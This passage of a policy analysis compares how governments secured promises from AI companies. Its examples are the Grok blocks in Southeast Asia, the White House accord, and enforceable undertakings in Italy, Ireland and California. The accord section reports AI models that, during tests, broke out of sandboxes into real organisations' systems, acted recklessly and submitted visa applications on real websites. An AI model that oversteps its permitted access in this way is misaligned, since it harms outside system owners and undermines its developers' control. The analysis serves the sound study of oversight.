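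Indonesia published four headings from X's letter, which are broad enough to cover almost any set of changes. Reports disagree on whether X had finished the work. According to VOI, X wrote that it had already implemented the measures, but ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes Sabar as referring to "concrete plans". The letter does not appear to be public, and IBTimes UK's *Indonesia is Able to Use Grok Again* noted that the specifics "remain under wraps". The Sun Malaysia pointed out that Malaysia's regulator did not say what measures X had taken.

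The clearest wording available is therefore X's worldwide statement of 14 January, which it did not address to any particular government. The statement covers less than it seems to. Conger and colleagues found that Grok afterwards largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. Aguda said his talks with xAI covered the app, the website and the social network, but Malaysia's announcement mentioned only Grok on X.

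### Why a block is stronger than a threatened bill

A threatened bill does a company little harm until a legislature passes it, and the company may reasonably hope that never happens, so it benefits from delay. When a government blocks a service, delay hurts the company instead, because it loses its users in that country until officials lift the block, and the officials can wait. Indonesia's ministry waited eighteen days after X's first promise and obtained a written one.

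Officials can also reimpose a block quickly, without a vote. Trajano (2026) notes in the RSIS commentary *Grok* that all three governments had previously blocked platforms over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they had the legal tools and experience. X therefore had good reason to believe Sabar when he warned that he might block Grok again. OpenAI had less reason to fear a Canadian bill that might not cover chatbots.

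Malaysia's case comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of a block's effect. Before the block, two formal notices had brought replies that the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, considered inadequate and pro forma. Ten days into the block, X's representatives made commitments in person. But X had announced its worldwide limits in between, while Britain, France and California were also investigating, so the Malaysian block can explain only part of the change.

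Singapore's experience suggests that the blocks may not have been necessary. Its regulator dealt with X under an existing online safety code instead of blocking Grok. On 20 January, the regulator said X had taken measures that included stopping Grok from producing non-consensual intimate images, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore in talks with X*. Malaysia announced about as much three days later. But the neighbours' blocks may have helped Singapore, since X had an interest in avoiding another one.

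The Philippine block added least to the pressure on X to change Grok worldwide, because X had announced that change two days earlier. Campaign Asia's *Philippines follows Indonesia, Malaysia to ban Grok over AI deepfakes* reports that the acting head of the cybercrime centre said X's pledge would not affect the decision. The government may have gained the promise of a modified Grok for the Philippines, which X's worldwide statement did not include. How much that promise mattered depends on which of the two official descriptions is right.

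### The limits of a block

A block affects every user, so the harm it does depends on what people use the service for. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December were requests for images. That is a large share, but many people wanted something else, such as an answer to a question. *PH's AI ban* (2026), an opinion article on DPEX Network, criticized the Philippine block as "bureaucratic overreach" and questioned its effect on liberty. Fahmi limited the disruption in Malaysia by restricting Grok and leaving the rest of X alone.

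That restraint also limited the protection. The block made it harder for people in Malaysia to create the images, but a person in another country could still find a Malaysian woman's photograph on X and ask Grok to undress her, and Malaysians could still see the result.

The block also did not stop every user in the country. The Manila Times reported that people in Malaysia and Indonesia might still reach the version of Grok built into X by changing their internet address settings or using a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. In The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH gov't moves to block Grok as officials flag deepfake risks*, Aguda acknowledged that he could not block Grok directly and that every internet provider had to do so. Trajano warns that bans by single countries can also push harmful content towards less regulated services.

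It is harder for a government to overcome X's control over where changes to Grok apply. X said it had changed edits by the public account everywhere, but Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reported that its geoblocking applies only where the law requires it. Unlike a worldwide change, a change limited to the Philippines does not protect Filipinos from users abroad, and users in the country may get around it with a VPN.

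Local changes also make a breach harder to prove. Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of apparently real people in about 3% of the public image conversations they sampled between 19 February and 27 March, after all three governments had agreed to restore access. This is evidence against X's worldwide statement, but to show that xAI had broken its promise to the Philippines, Philippine officials would need to run the same requests from inside the country, on the app and the website as well as on X.

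## The White House accord after AI models broke into outside systems

The White House accord followed incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems while their developers were testing them, whereas the Canadian and Southeast Asian agreements followed harms that people did with a chatbot's help. The US government was also in a stronger legal position than the governments in those cases, since no government has more legal reach over the six American signatories. Yet hours before the signing, President Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Read the deal* (2026).

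### The break-ins

Developers measure how useful a model would be to a hacker by giving it hacking exercises in a closed test environment. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that models had gone beyond the exercises and entered real organisations' systems.

Anthropic disclosed four such cases between 30 July and 9 September. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic blamed both the mistake and the models' behaviour. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what the developers wanted, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

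OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own. In September, The Indian Express reported the first known case at Google, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI's case had the greatest political effect. It involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and Duball credits it with setting off the latest push for AI safety. He adds that, on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in.

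Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies. To prevent more of them, a government needs developers to notice a break-in, admit it and fix the cause. Of these three steps, the accord deals with noticing and fixing.

### Who wrote the accord and who signed it

Six executives signed alongside Trump on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote at its developer conference that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

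Reports from September call Musk's company xAI, and reports from December call it SpaceX. For example, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists him as "of xAI", while Stan names SpaceX in reporting the December deadlines. SpaceX owns xAI and Musk runs both, so there are still six signatories. The difference could matter because the accord requires a committee of the board of directors. If SpaceX is the party, that committee presumably belongs to a board that also oversees rockets and satellites.

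Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own AI models, did not sign the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the signatories agreed on the text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. A statute would have covered both companies whether or not they agreed to it.

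The history of the draft suggests that industry leaders pushed for the accord, although Basu writes that Trump "extracted" it from the companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Stan reports that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

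In Canada, Solomon had turned down OpenAI's first offer and asked for more. The White House could not easily do the same, since a president who opposes legislation cannot easily threaten companies with it. The pressure on the companies came instead from the break-ins, an election campaign, and executives within the industry who wanted to slow development. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns only the day before. Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, Rugaber and colleagues note. A programme of audits probably suited him better, because it lets each company set its own pace of development.

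In early September, before the dinner, the administration was considering two models for an AI regulator, both run by industry, and Zuckerberg had reportedly telephoned Trump about a proposed regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). The accord therefore continued an approach the administration already favoured.

The companies also benefited, as Trump repeated his support for the rapid expansion of data centres, which many communities oppose. He said the executives had agreed to win those communities over, for example by giving more money to local schools. None of the accord's four layers contains that promise. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donations make the two sides look less like a regulator and the companies it regulates,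 though they don't show that donors shaped the text.

### The four layers

The document has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models. "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred term for AI, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), though the term usually means an AI far beyond human ability. The document has one page of commitments and one page of signatures.

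The signatories agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits. First, internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as their developers want, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

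If a model gets out of a test environment again, the first layer should stop it or at least raise an alarm. If no alarm sounds, the internal team should find out why, the auditor should check whether the team did its job, and the committee should make the managers fix the fault. Banks control their risks in a similar way, but government supervisors can also inspect banks, and the accord has no equivalent to that inspection.

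The second layer comes closest to addressing the failure that The New York Times described at OpenAI, where staff raised concerns and executives did not act on them. The signatories agreed to "empower" the internal team but did not specify whether it could stop a test or delay a release. Without that power, the team's warnings could be ignored.

The promise to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" belongs to the first layer. (Duball's article has "intended ways", evidently a mistake, since it reverses the meaning.) On a plain reading of "ensure", a single new break-in would breach the promise. "Unintended" is looser. It allows legitimate security work, in which a company hires somebody to attack its own systems, but it makes compliance depend on what the developer intended. The owner of a hacked system would more naturally ask whether anyone had permission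 to enter it.

The signatories also wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and said they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required it. Basu calls the reference to law vague. It gives no date or condition, so a company could support it and still oppose every bill in Congress.

### What the text leaves out

The September text gave no dates, so a company that had completed none of the four layers by the end of 2027 could truthfully have said it was still working on them.

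The accord also sets no standard for the audits. The external auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. If a developer planned to review the records of its test environments once a month, an auditor could confirm that it did so and give it a clean report, even though a model that escaped the day after a review would go unnoticed for weeks. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write. The accord also does not specify how much the auditor may see, how often it must return, or what would make it independent of the company that chooses and pays it.

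The signatories wrote that the four layers would give their customers and the public confidence in the technology, although the public may never see an audit report. The federal government has also not published the framework for testing AI models that it drew up in August 2026.

The text also did not name an enforcer or a penalty. In remarks to reporters that day, Trump said he would appoint an official to oversee the agreement, after consulting the industry, and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He also said that the authorities would catch people who misuse AI, and listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he omitted the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The three bodies he named investigate crimes and threats to national security, and have no obvious reason to act against a company for failing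 to hire an auditor.

### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is not a legal category. The phrase implies at least that no court could order a company to carry out the four layers. It could also mean that the signatories are obliged to carry them out because they promised to, and their statement that they would act even without a law supports that reading.

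It is harder to say to whom the signatories owe their promise. If they owe it to Trump, he can excuse or overlook a breach. If they owe it to one another, a company that has spent money on keeping its promise has a motive to complain about a rival that hasn't. It could do so at the regular meetings the signatories agreed to hold to update their safety standards, although none of them has a right to see another's audit. If they owe it to the public, the main penalty for a breach is shame, which depends on publicity. Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge after a newspaper had revealed the closed account and a premier had asked him to apologise. A critical audit that stays with a board committee puts no such pressure on anyone.

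Trump also compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". The comparison fails on enforcement, because American courts can make unwilling people follow the Constitution but not the accord.

The companies remain subject to ordinary law in the meantime. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident in a California court, Duball reports. The plaintiffs allege that the break-in violated the state's computer fraud statute and that the model's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. If they win, OpenAI will be liable under a law that predates the accord for the kind of conduct that the accord's hacking clause forbids.

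### The task force

By mid-October the administration had a body to deal with the companies, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Another incident prompted its first "action". A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). On 9 October Anthropic had published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies.

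Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord had left out this step, in which a company admits to a break-in. The demand is not a legal duty, because Congress has passed no law letting the task force punish a company for staying silent.

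Anthropic's response was more specific than anything in the accord. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although it judged that the unintended actions had minimal impact. A model that cannot reach the internet during a test is much less likely to break into someone else's system. The accord could have called on every signatory to take a similar step, or at least to explain why a particular test needed a live connection.

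The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The council will evaluate risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is the most relevant to the break-ins, and the council's work on it could supply the audit standard that the accord lacks, if the report is detailed enough and the companies accept it.

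### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House then published dated commitments on one of its X accounts. The table compares them with the four layers.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place | What the standards must contain; when the controls must be fully working |
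| Internal team | Form the team | | What the team can stop or delay |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | | When the audit must finish; what the auditor measures against; who sees the result |
| Board committee | | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

The dates close the most obvious gap in the September text. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. It does in one respect, because from 1 January a journalist or senator can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and expect a yes or no. The roadmaps are also the first documents the companies have agreed to make public under the accord.

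The accord's wording is softer than some headlines suggest. In Stan's list of the commitments, the companies "aim" to hold the board meetings. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House used "will aim" for the measures in general. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) instead writes that the companies "must" meet the deadlines. "Aim" is probably the safer reading, since the accord is voluntary and a company that misses a target can still say it tried.

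The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December, agree on a start in the summer and receive a report in 2028 without missing any deadline. The order of the steps is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Board committees are due to review compliance by the end of January, when few audits, if any, will have produced results, so at their first meetings the directors will mostly hear from company staff.

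The new controls are to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term that Faisal notes nobody has defined. The companies also agreed to produce roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. The September text lists chemical threats alongside these two, but reports of the December commitments mention no roadmap for them.

The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft founded with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 2023. Using one channel instead of six is simpler for everyone, but if the forum reports on the industry as a whole, officials could find it harder to notice that a particular company has fallen behind. The government will also be discussing the accord through a body that one of the non-signatories helped to create.

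### Arguments over self-policing

Trump's argument for leaving the work to the companies is partly practical. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, because they are so complex. Developers do know their models better than any official does, but the same objection applies to the external auditors in the third layer. If outsiders can assess the models well enough to make an audit worthwhile, a government inspector with the same access and skills could too.

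Johnson gave a different reason for not legislating. He said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. That is a fair objection to detailed technical rules. It is less convincing against a simple duty, such as telling an organisation that a model has broken into its systems, which would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. Trump also presents AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. On that view, any rule that slows American developers is dangerous, and a promise has the advantage that a company can drop it if it becomes too burdensome. The same freedom makes a promise less reliable as protection against another break-in.

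David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has given the accord qualified support. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

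Two of the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called the accord a start but seem to have meant different things. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that it was only "a start", that AI carries "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg stressed that the whole industry could agree to it. An agreement that every company will sign tends to require only what the least willing of them will accept, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even this one.

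Many safety advocates want AI development to slow down, which the accord does not address. The issue of Hiscott and Hendrycks' newsletter that reported the signing also covered Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. He argued that the race drives companies to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American people. A developer that spends an extra month securing its tests pays for that month itself and may lose ground to its rivals. If it skips the work and a model escapes, another company suffers much of the damage. Audits might reveal that choice to a board, but they do not make skipping the work more expensive.

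In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws would apply to harms from chatbots.

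## Agreements that a court or regulator can enforce

Authorities have used existing laws to negotiate with AI companies, despite uncertainty about which laws apply to AI. Between 2023 and 2025, two Italian regulators, an Irish regulator and the attorneys general of California and Delaware did so under statutes on privacy, consumer protection or charities that were not written with chatbots in mind. The companies made promises, as they later did in Ottawa, Kuala Lumpur and Washington, but these authorities had legal recourse if a company broke a promise.

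### ChatGPT's return to Italy

Italy's dispute with OpenAI is the closest precedent for the Grok blocks. On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stepped in after press reports of the breach, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later reviewed the case. On 30 March the Garante used an emergency procedure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to temporarily ban OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI responded by closing the service to users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

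On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet. It held a video call with the Garante's board two days later, then sent letters offering to cooperate and asking for the ban to be lifted. Up to this point the case resembles the Philippine one. But the Garante then wrote OpenAI's offer into a binding order, the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which it published in full.

The order lists nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. Those seven included a public notice explaining how OpenAI used personal data to train its models, online tools for objecting to that use and for correcting false information about a person, and a question about age to screen out minors. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, after agreeing on the content with the Garante, and submit a plan for verifying users' ages by 31 May.

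The Garante would lift the ban only once OpenAI had put the seven measures in place. OpenAI had to report on them by 30 April and on the other two measures as they fell due, and the GDPR allows a fine for ignoring a request to report. The Garante reserved the right to impose urgent restrictions again if the company did too little, and it kept investigating possible violations. The order did not provide for an independent test, but anybody who opened ChatGPT in Italy could see most of the seven measures. The service returned on 28 April.

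In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for five alleged violations. One was failing to carry out the information campaign, which was due about two weeks after the service came back. By then the Garante had given up its strongest leverage, which was keeping the service out of the Italian market. If the allegation is right, OpenAI met the conditions for the service's return but neglected one that was due later.

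The Rome court annulled the Garante's decision, including the fine, on 18 March 2026 because the Garante should have passed the pending case to Ireland. A company that operates across the EU normally answers to the data protection regulator of the country where it has its main EU establishment, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act against it. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court disagreed.

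According to PPC Land, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the European record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

An authority that relies on a penalty must still have jurisdiction when it imposes the penalty, which may be long after the company made its promise. The judgment does not remove the emergency power under the GDPR, which lets any national regulator take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. The Garante could probably restrict a chatbot again in a crisis, but it would usually depend on Ireland's regulator to impose a lasting penalty on a company established in Ireland.

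### X's undertaking to the Irish High Court

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is also the lead regulator for X. From 7 May 2024, X used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data* reports that X added a dedicated opt-out only in mid-July and, because of "a technical mistake", did not offer it to everyone at once. The Commission told the court that X had refused to stop using the posts or to postpone the next version of Grok.

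Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Data Protection Commission ask the High Court for an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing of personal data. The Commission first used it on 8 August 2024, against X. X called the requested orders "draconian" and asked for an adjournment to prepare its defence. The judge, Leonie Reynolds, would not grant one without an undertaking. X gave the undertaking that day and said it would stop processing the posts the next morning.

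On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent, agreeing to delete the posts it had collected for Grok between 7 May and 1 August and not to process them again, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). X's barrister told the judge that it had already deleted them. The court struck out the case without further order, and X maintained that it had complied with the GDPR throughout.

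The Data Protection Commission (2024) did not announce an inspection to confirm the deletion or a date for a report, so the evidence that X kept its promise is a barrister's statement. This is stronger evidence than a company's press release, because a lawyer who knowingly misleads a judge risks losing their career. Breaking the undertaking would also be contempt of court, which a judge can punish without a new law or agreement. By contrast, breaking the assurances that X gave Malaysia sixteen months later was not an offence in itself.

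The undertaking covers only about twelve weeks of posts, although the Commission had asked the court to restrict X's use of personal data for any AI system. The reported terms cover the posts but not any model X had already trained on them. Reynolds said in August that X appeared to be using the data for an early version of Grok. X replied that it had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts. The case ended without a ruling on whether the training was lawful, and the Commission instead asked the board of European data protection regulators for an opinion on AI training in general.

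### DeepSeek's warnings in Italian

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. On 2 April 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for telling users too little about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that AI models sometimes produce. Its decision does not mention any particular false answer or injured user, so the AGCM was responding to a known defect rather than an incident. DeepSeek already displayed a warning, but it was in English and read only "Generated by AI, for reference only".

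Article 27 of Italy's Consumer Code allows the AGCM to make a company's proposed commitments binding and close the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. DeepSeek first proposed commitments in September and improved them twice, and the AGCM accepted the final version on 16 December (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek promised to place a permanent notice in Italian below the chat box, telling users to always check answers, and a similar one on the sign-up page. It also promised to add a warning inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and to translate its terms of use into Italian. Finally, it agreed to work on reducing hallucinations through better training data, further training and access to current information.

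The company had 90 days to do all this and 120 days from notification of the decision to report that it had done so. If it fails, the AGCM can reopen the case and must impose a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million. If it fails repeatedly, its business can be suspended for up to 30 days. The AGCM can also reopen the case if the facts change or if DeepSeek supplied incomplete or misleading information.

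These terms are far more exact than anything in OpenAI's letter to Canada, except on reducing hallucinations. DeepSeek did not say how many fewer false answers its models would give, or how anyone would count them. An official can quickly check whether a banner appears, but the promise to improve the models is about as hard to enforce as OpenAI's promise to strengthen its referral criteria. The AGCM seems to have understood this, since it judged the new warnings sufficient by themselves and treated the technical work as a welcome addition.

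DeepSeek told the AGCM that it had no office outside China. Italy could therefore struggle to collect a fine, though DeepSeek would presumably weigh refusing to pay against the risk of losing access to Italian users.

Settling with one regulator does not necessarily protect a company from the others, and in this case Italian regulators also disagreed over jurisdiction. The communications regulator refused to give the opinion that the AGCM had requested, arguing that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so fell under its own authority through the EU's Digital Services Act. To rebut this, AGCM staff typed a greeting into both DeepSeek and Google. DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how they were, while Google returned results about a song by Dalida. The communications regulator still reserved the right to act, and a third authority, the Garante, had already dealt with DeepSeek's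 use of personal data in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025).

The AGCM has since used the same method with the French developer Mistral and with Nova AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reported on 30 April that permanent warnings had been added. It links to all three decisions and sets of commitments.

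### OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended that control. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in that state. He said he would "not be in court opposing" the revised plan (Fortune, 2025), which indicates that OpenAI stood to avoid a court challenge by negotiating.

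The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025 deals with the company's restructuring and does not mention the death of any user. Clause 12 comes closest to addressing a specific harm. It commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". A breach of that commitment would be hard to prove unless OpenAI stopped protecting teenagers altogether.

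The clauses on who controls safety decisions are much firmer. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The White House accord, signed eleven months later, does not specify such a power. OpenAI's committee already had this power before the memorandum, but the company must now notify Bonta before making any material change to it.

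The memorandum also requires senior managers to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. It must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense.

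If OpenAI breaks a promise, the San Francisco Superior Court settles the dispute. The memorandum sets no fine, so Attorney General Bonta would have to sue and persuade a judge to order a remedy. His agreement not to object to the restructuring also depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, which gives the company a reason to be truthful. However, a judge might well hesitate to order a remedy as drastic as unwinding a completed restructuring.

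Delaware obtained largely the same terms, including the committee's power to halt a release and advance notice of significant governance changes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a group that campaigned against the original plan, counts twenty concessions to the two states. The group calls the outcome a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Another critic, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Enforcement has a related limit, because a court can make OpenAI keep a committee with the power to stop a release but cannot easily make the committee use that power.

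### The parts of an enforceable undertaking

| | ChatGPT in Italy | X in Ireland | DeepSeek in Italy | OpenAI in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | GDPR, Article 58 | Data Protection Act 2018, section 134 | Consumer Code, Article 27 | Charity supervision law |
| Addressee | Data protection authority | High Court | Competition authority | Attorney general |
| Published text | Full order | Summaries by the regulator and the press | Decision and commitments | Full memorandum |
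| Reporting date | 30 April 2023, then each later deadline | None announced | Within 120 days of notification | Quarterly and half-yearly meetings; annual public report |
| Consequence of a breach | New restrictions or a fine | Contempt of court | Reopened case, fine, suspension for repeated breach | Lawsuit, with no set penalty |

The statutory basis matters most because it lets the authority act without the company's further consent. Naming a recipient for reports makes someone responsible for noticing when one is late. Publication fixes the wording. In the Philippines, two agencies described the same promise about Grok differently within days, which could not happen with the DeepSeek commitments because their text was published.

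A reporting deadline works best when it falls before the company gets what it wants. OpenAI had to put seven measures in place before it could return to Italy, and the promise it allegedly broke was one it could fulfil after returning. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could also have required reporting first.

The threat of reopening a case may deter a company as much as a fine, since it would revive the investigation the company bargained its way out of. DeepSeek faces both threats. California's attorney general can go to court but has no set scale of penalties. In Ireland, the court has severe powers, but the public record shows no routine way for it to learn of a breach.

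### Deaths, injuries and the missing settlement

No attorney general appears to have reached an enforceable settlement with a chatbot company over a user's death or injury, though several are suing. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and psychological harm. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. A private settlement like this can compensate a family, but other parents cannot tell from it whether the product has become safer.

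State lawsuits seek public remedies. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month and asked for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Florida sued OpenAI in June. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violent attacks. OpenAI responded that its protections for young people lead the industry and that it wants rules for every AI company, "not just one company".

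The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), and could get them through either a judgment or a settlement. Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), which gives the states reason to expect that large technology companies will settle. OpenAI's memorandum with California does not block the states' lawsuits, because it expressly leaves other litigation unaffected.

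Character.AI's bankruptcy shows the risk of relying on a promise that nobody can enforce. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), forty attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court on 14 October that these restrictions were incomplete and not compulsory, and that a buyer could reverse them. They asked for protections in any sale. If the company had given the restrictions as an undertaking to a court, the states would at least have had an existing obligation to defend.

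### What enforceability costs

A regulator can insist only on what its statute covers. The Garante's order dealt with personal data and age checks because the GDPR covers them, and it would have done little for someone ChatGPT had encouraged to commit violence. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, reached OpenAI's safety decisions through charity law, which helps explain why the California memorandum describes the appointment of directors at length but has only one sentence about teenagers. A minister negotiating informally can ask for anything. Evan Solomon, for example, pressed OpenAI to review its old cases.

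Formal negotiation is also usually slower. The AGCM took eight and a half months to reach a decision on DeepSeek and just as long on Mistral (AGCM, 2026). Jennings took more than a year and Bonta about a year and a half, while OpenAI's letter to Canada came 16 days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But the Garante set its conditions 12 days after imposing its ban, and X gave its first undertaking on the day of the hearing. In both cases, the regulator had an emergency power to stop the conduct, or to ask a judge to stop it, before it had finished investigating. Speed seems to depend more on whether the regulator has such a power than on whether the promise is binding.

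Settlements also leave the law unclear. X denied any breach, the AGCM closed its three cases without finding a breach, and the Rome court ruled only on jurisdiction. A regulator that faces a similar complaint has no ruling on the substance to cite, and the company involved can argue that it has done nothing wrong.

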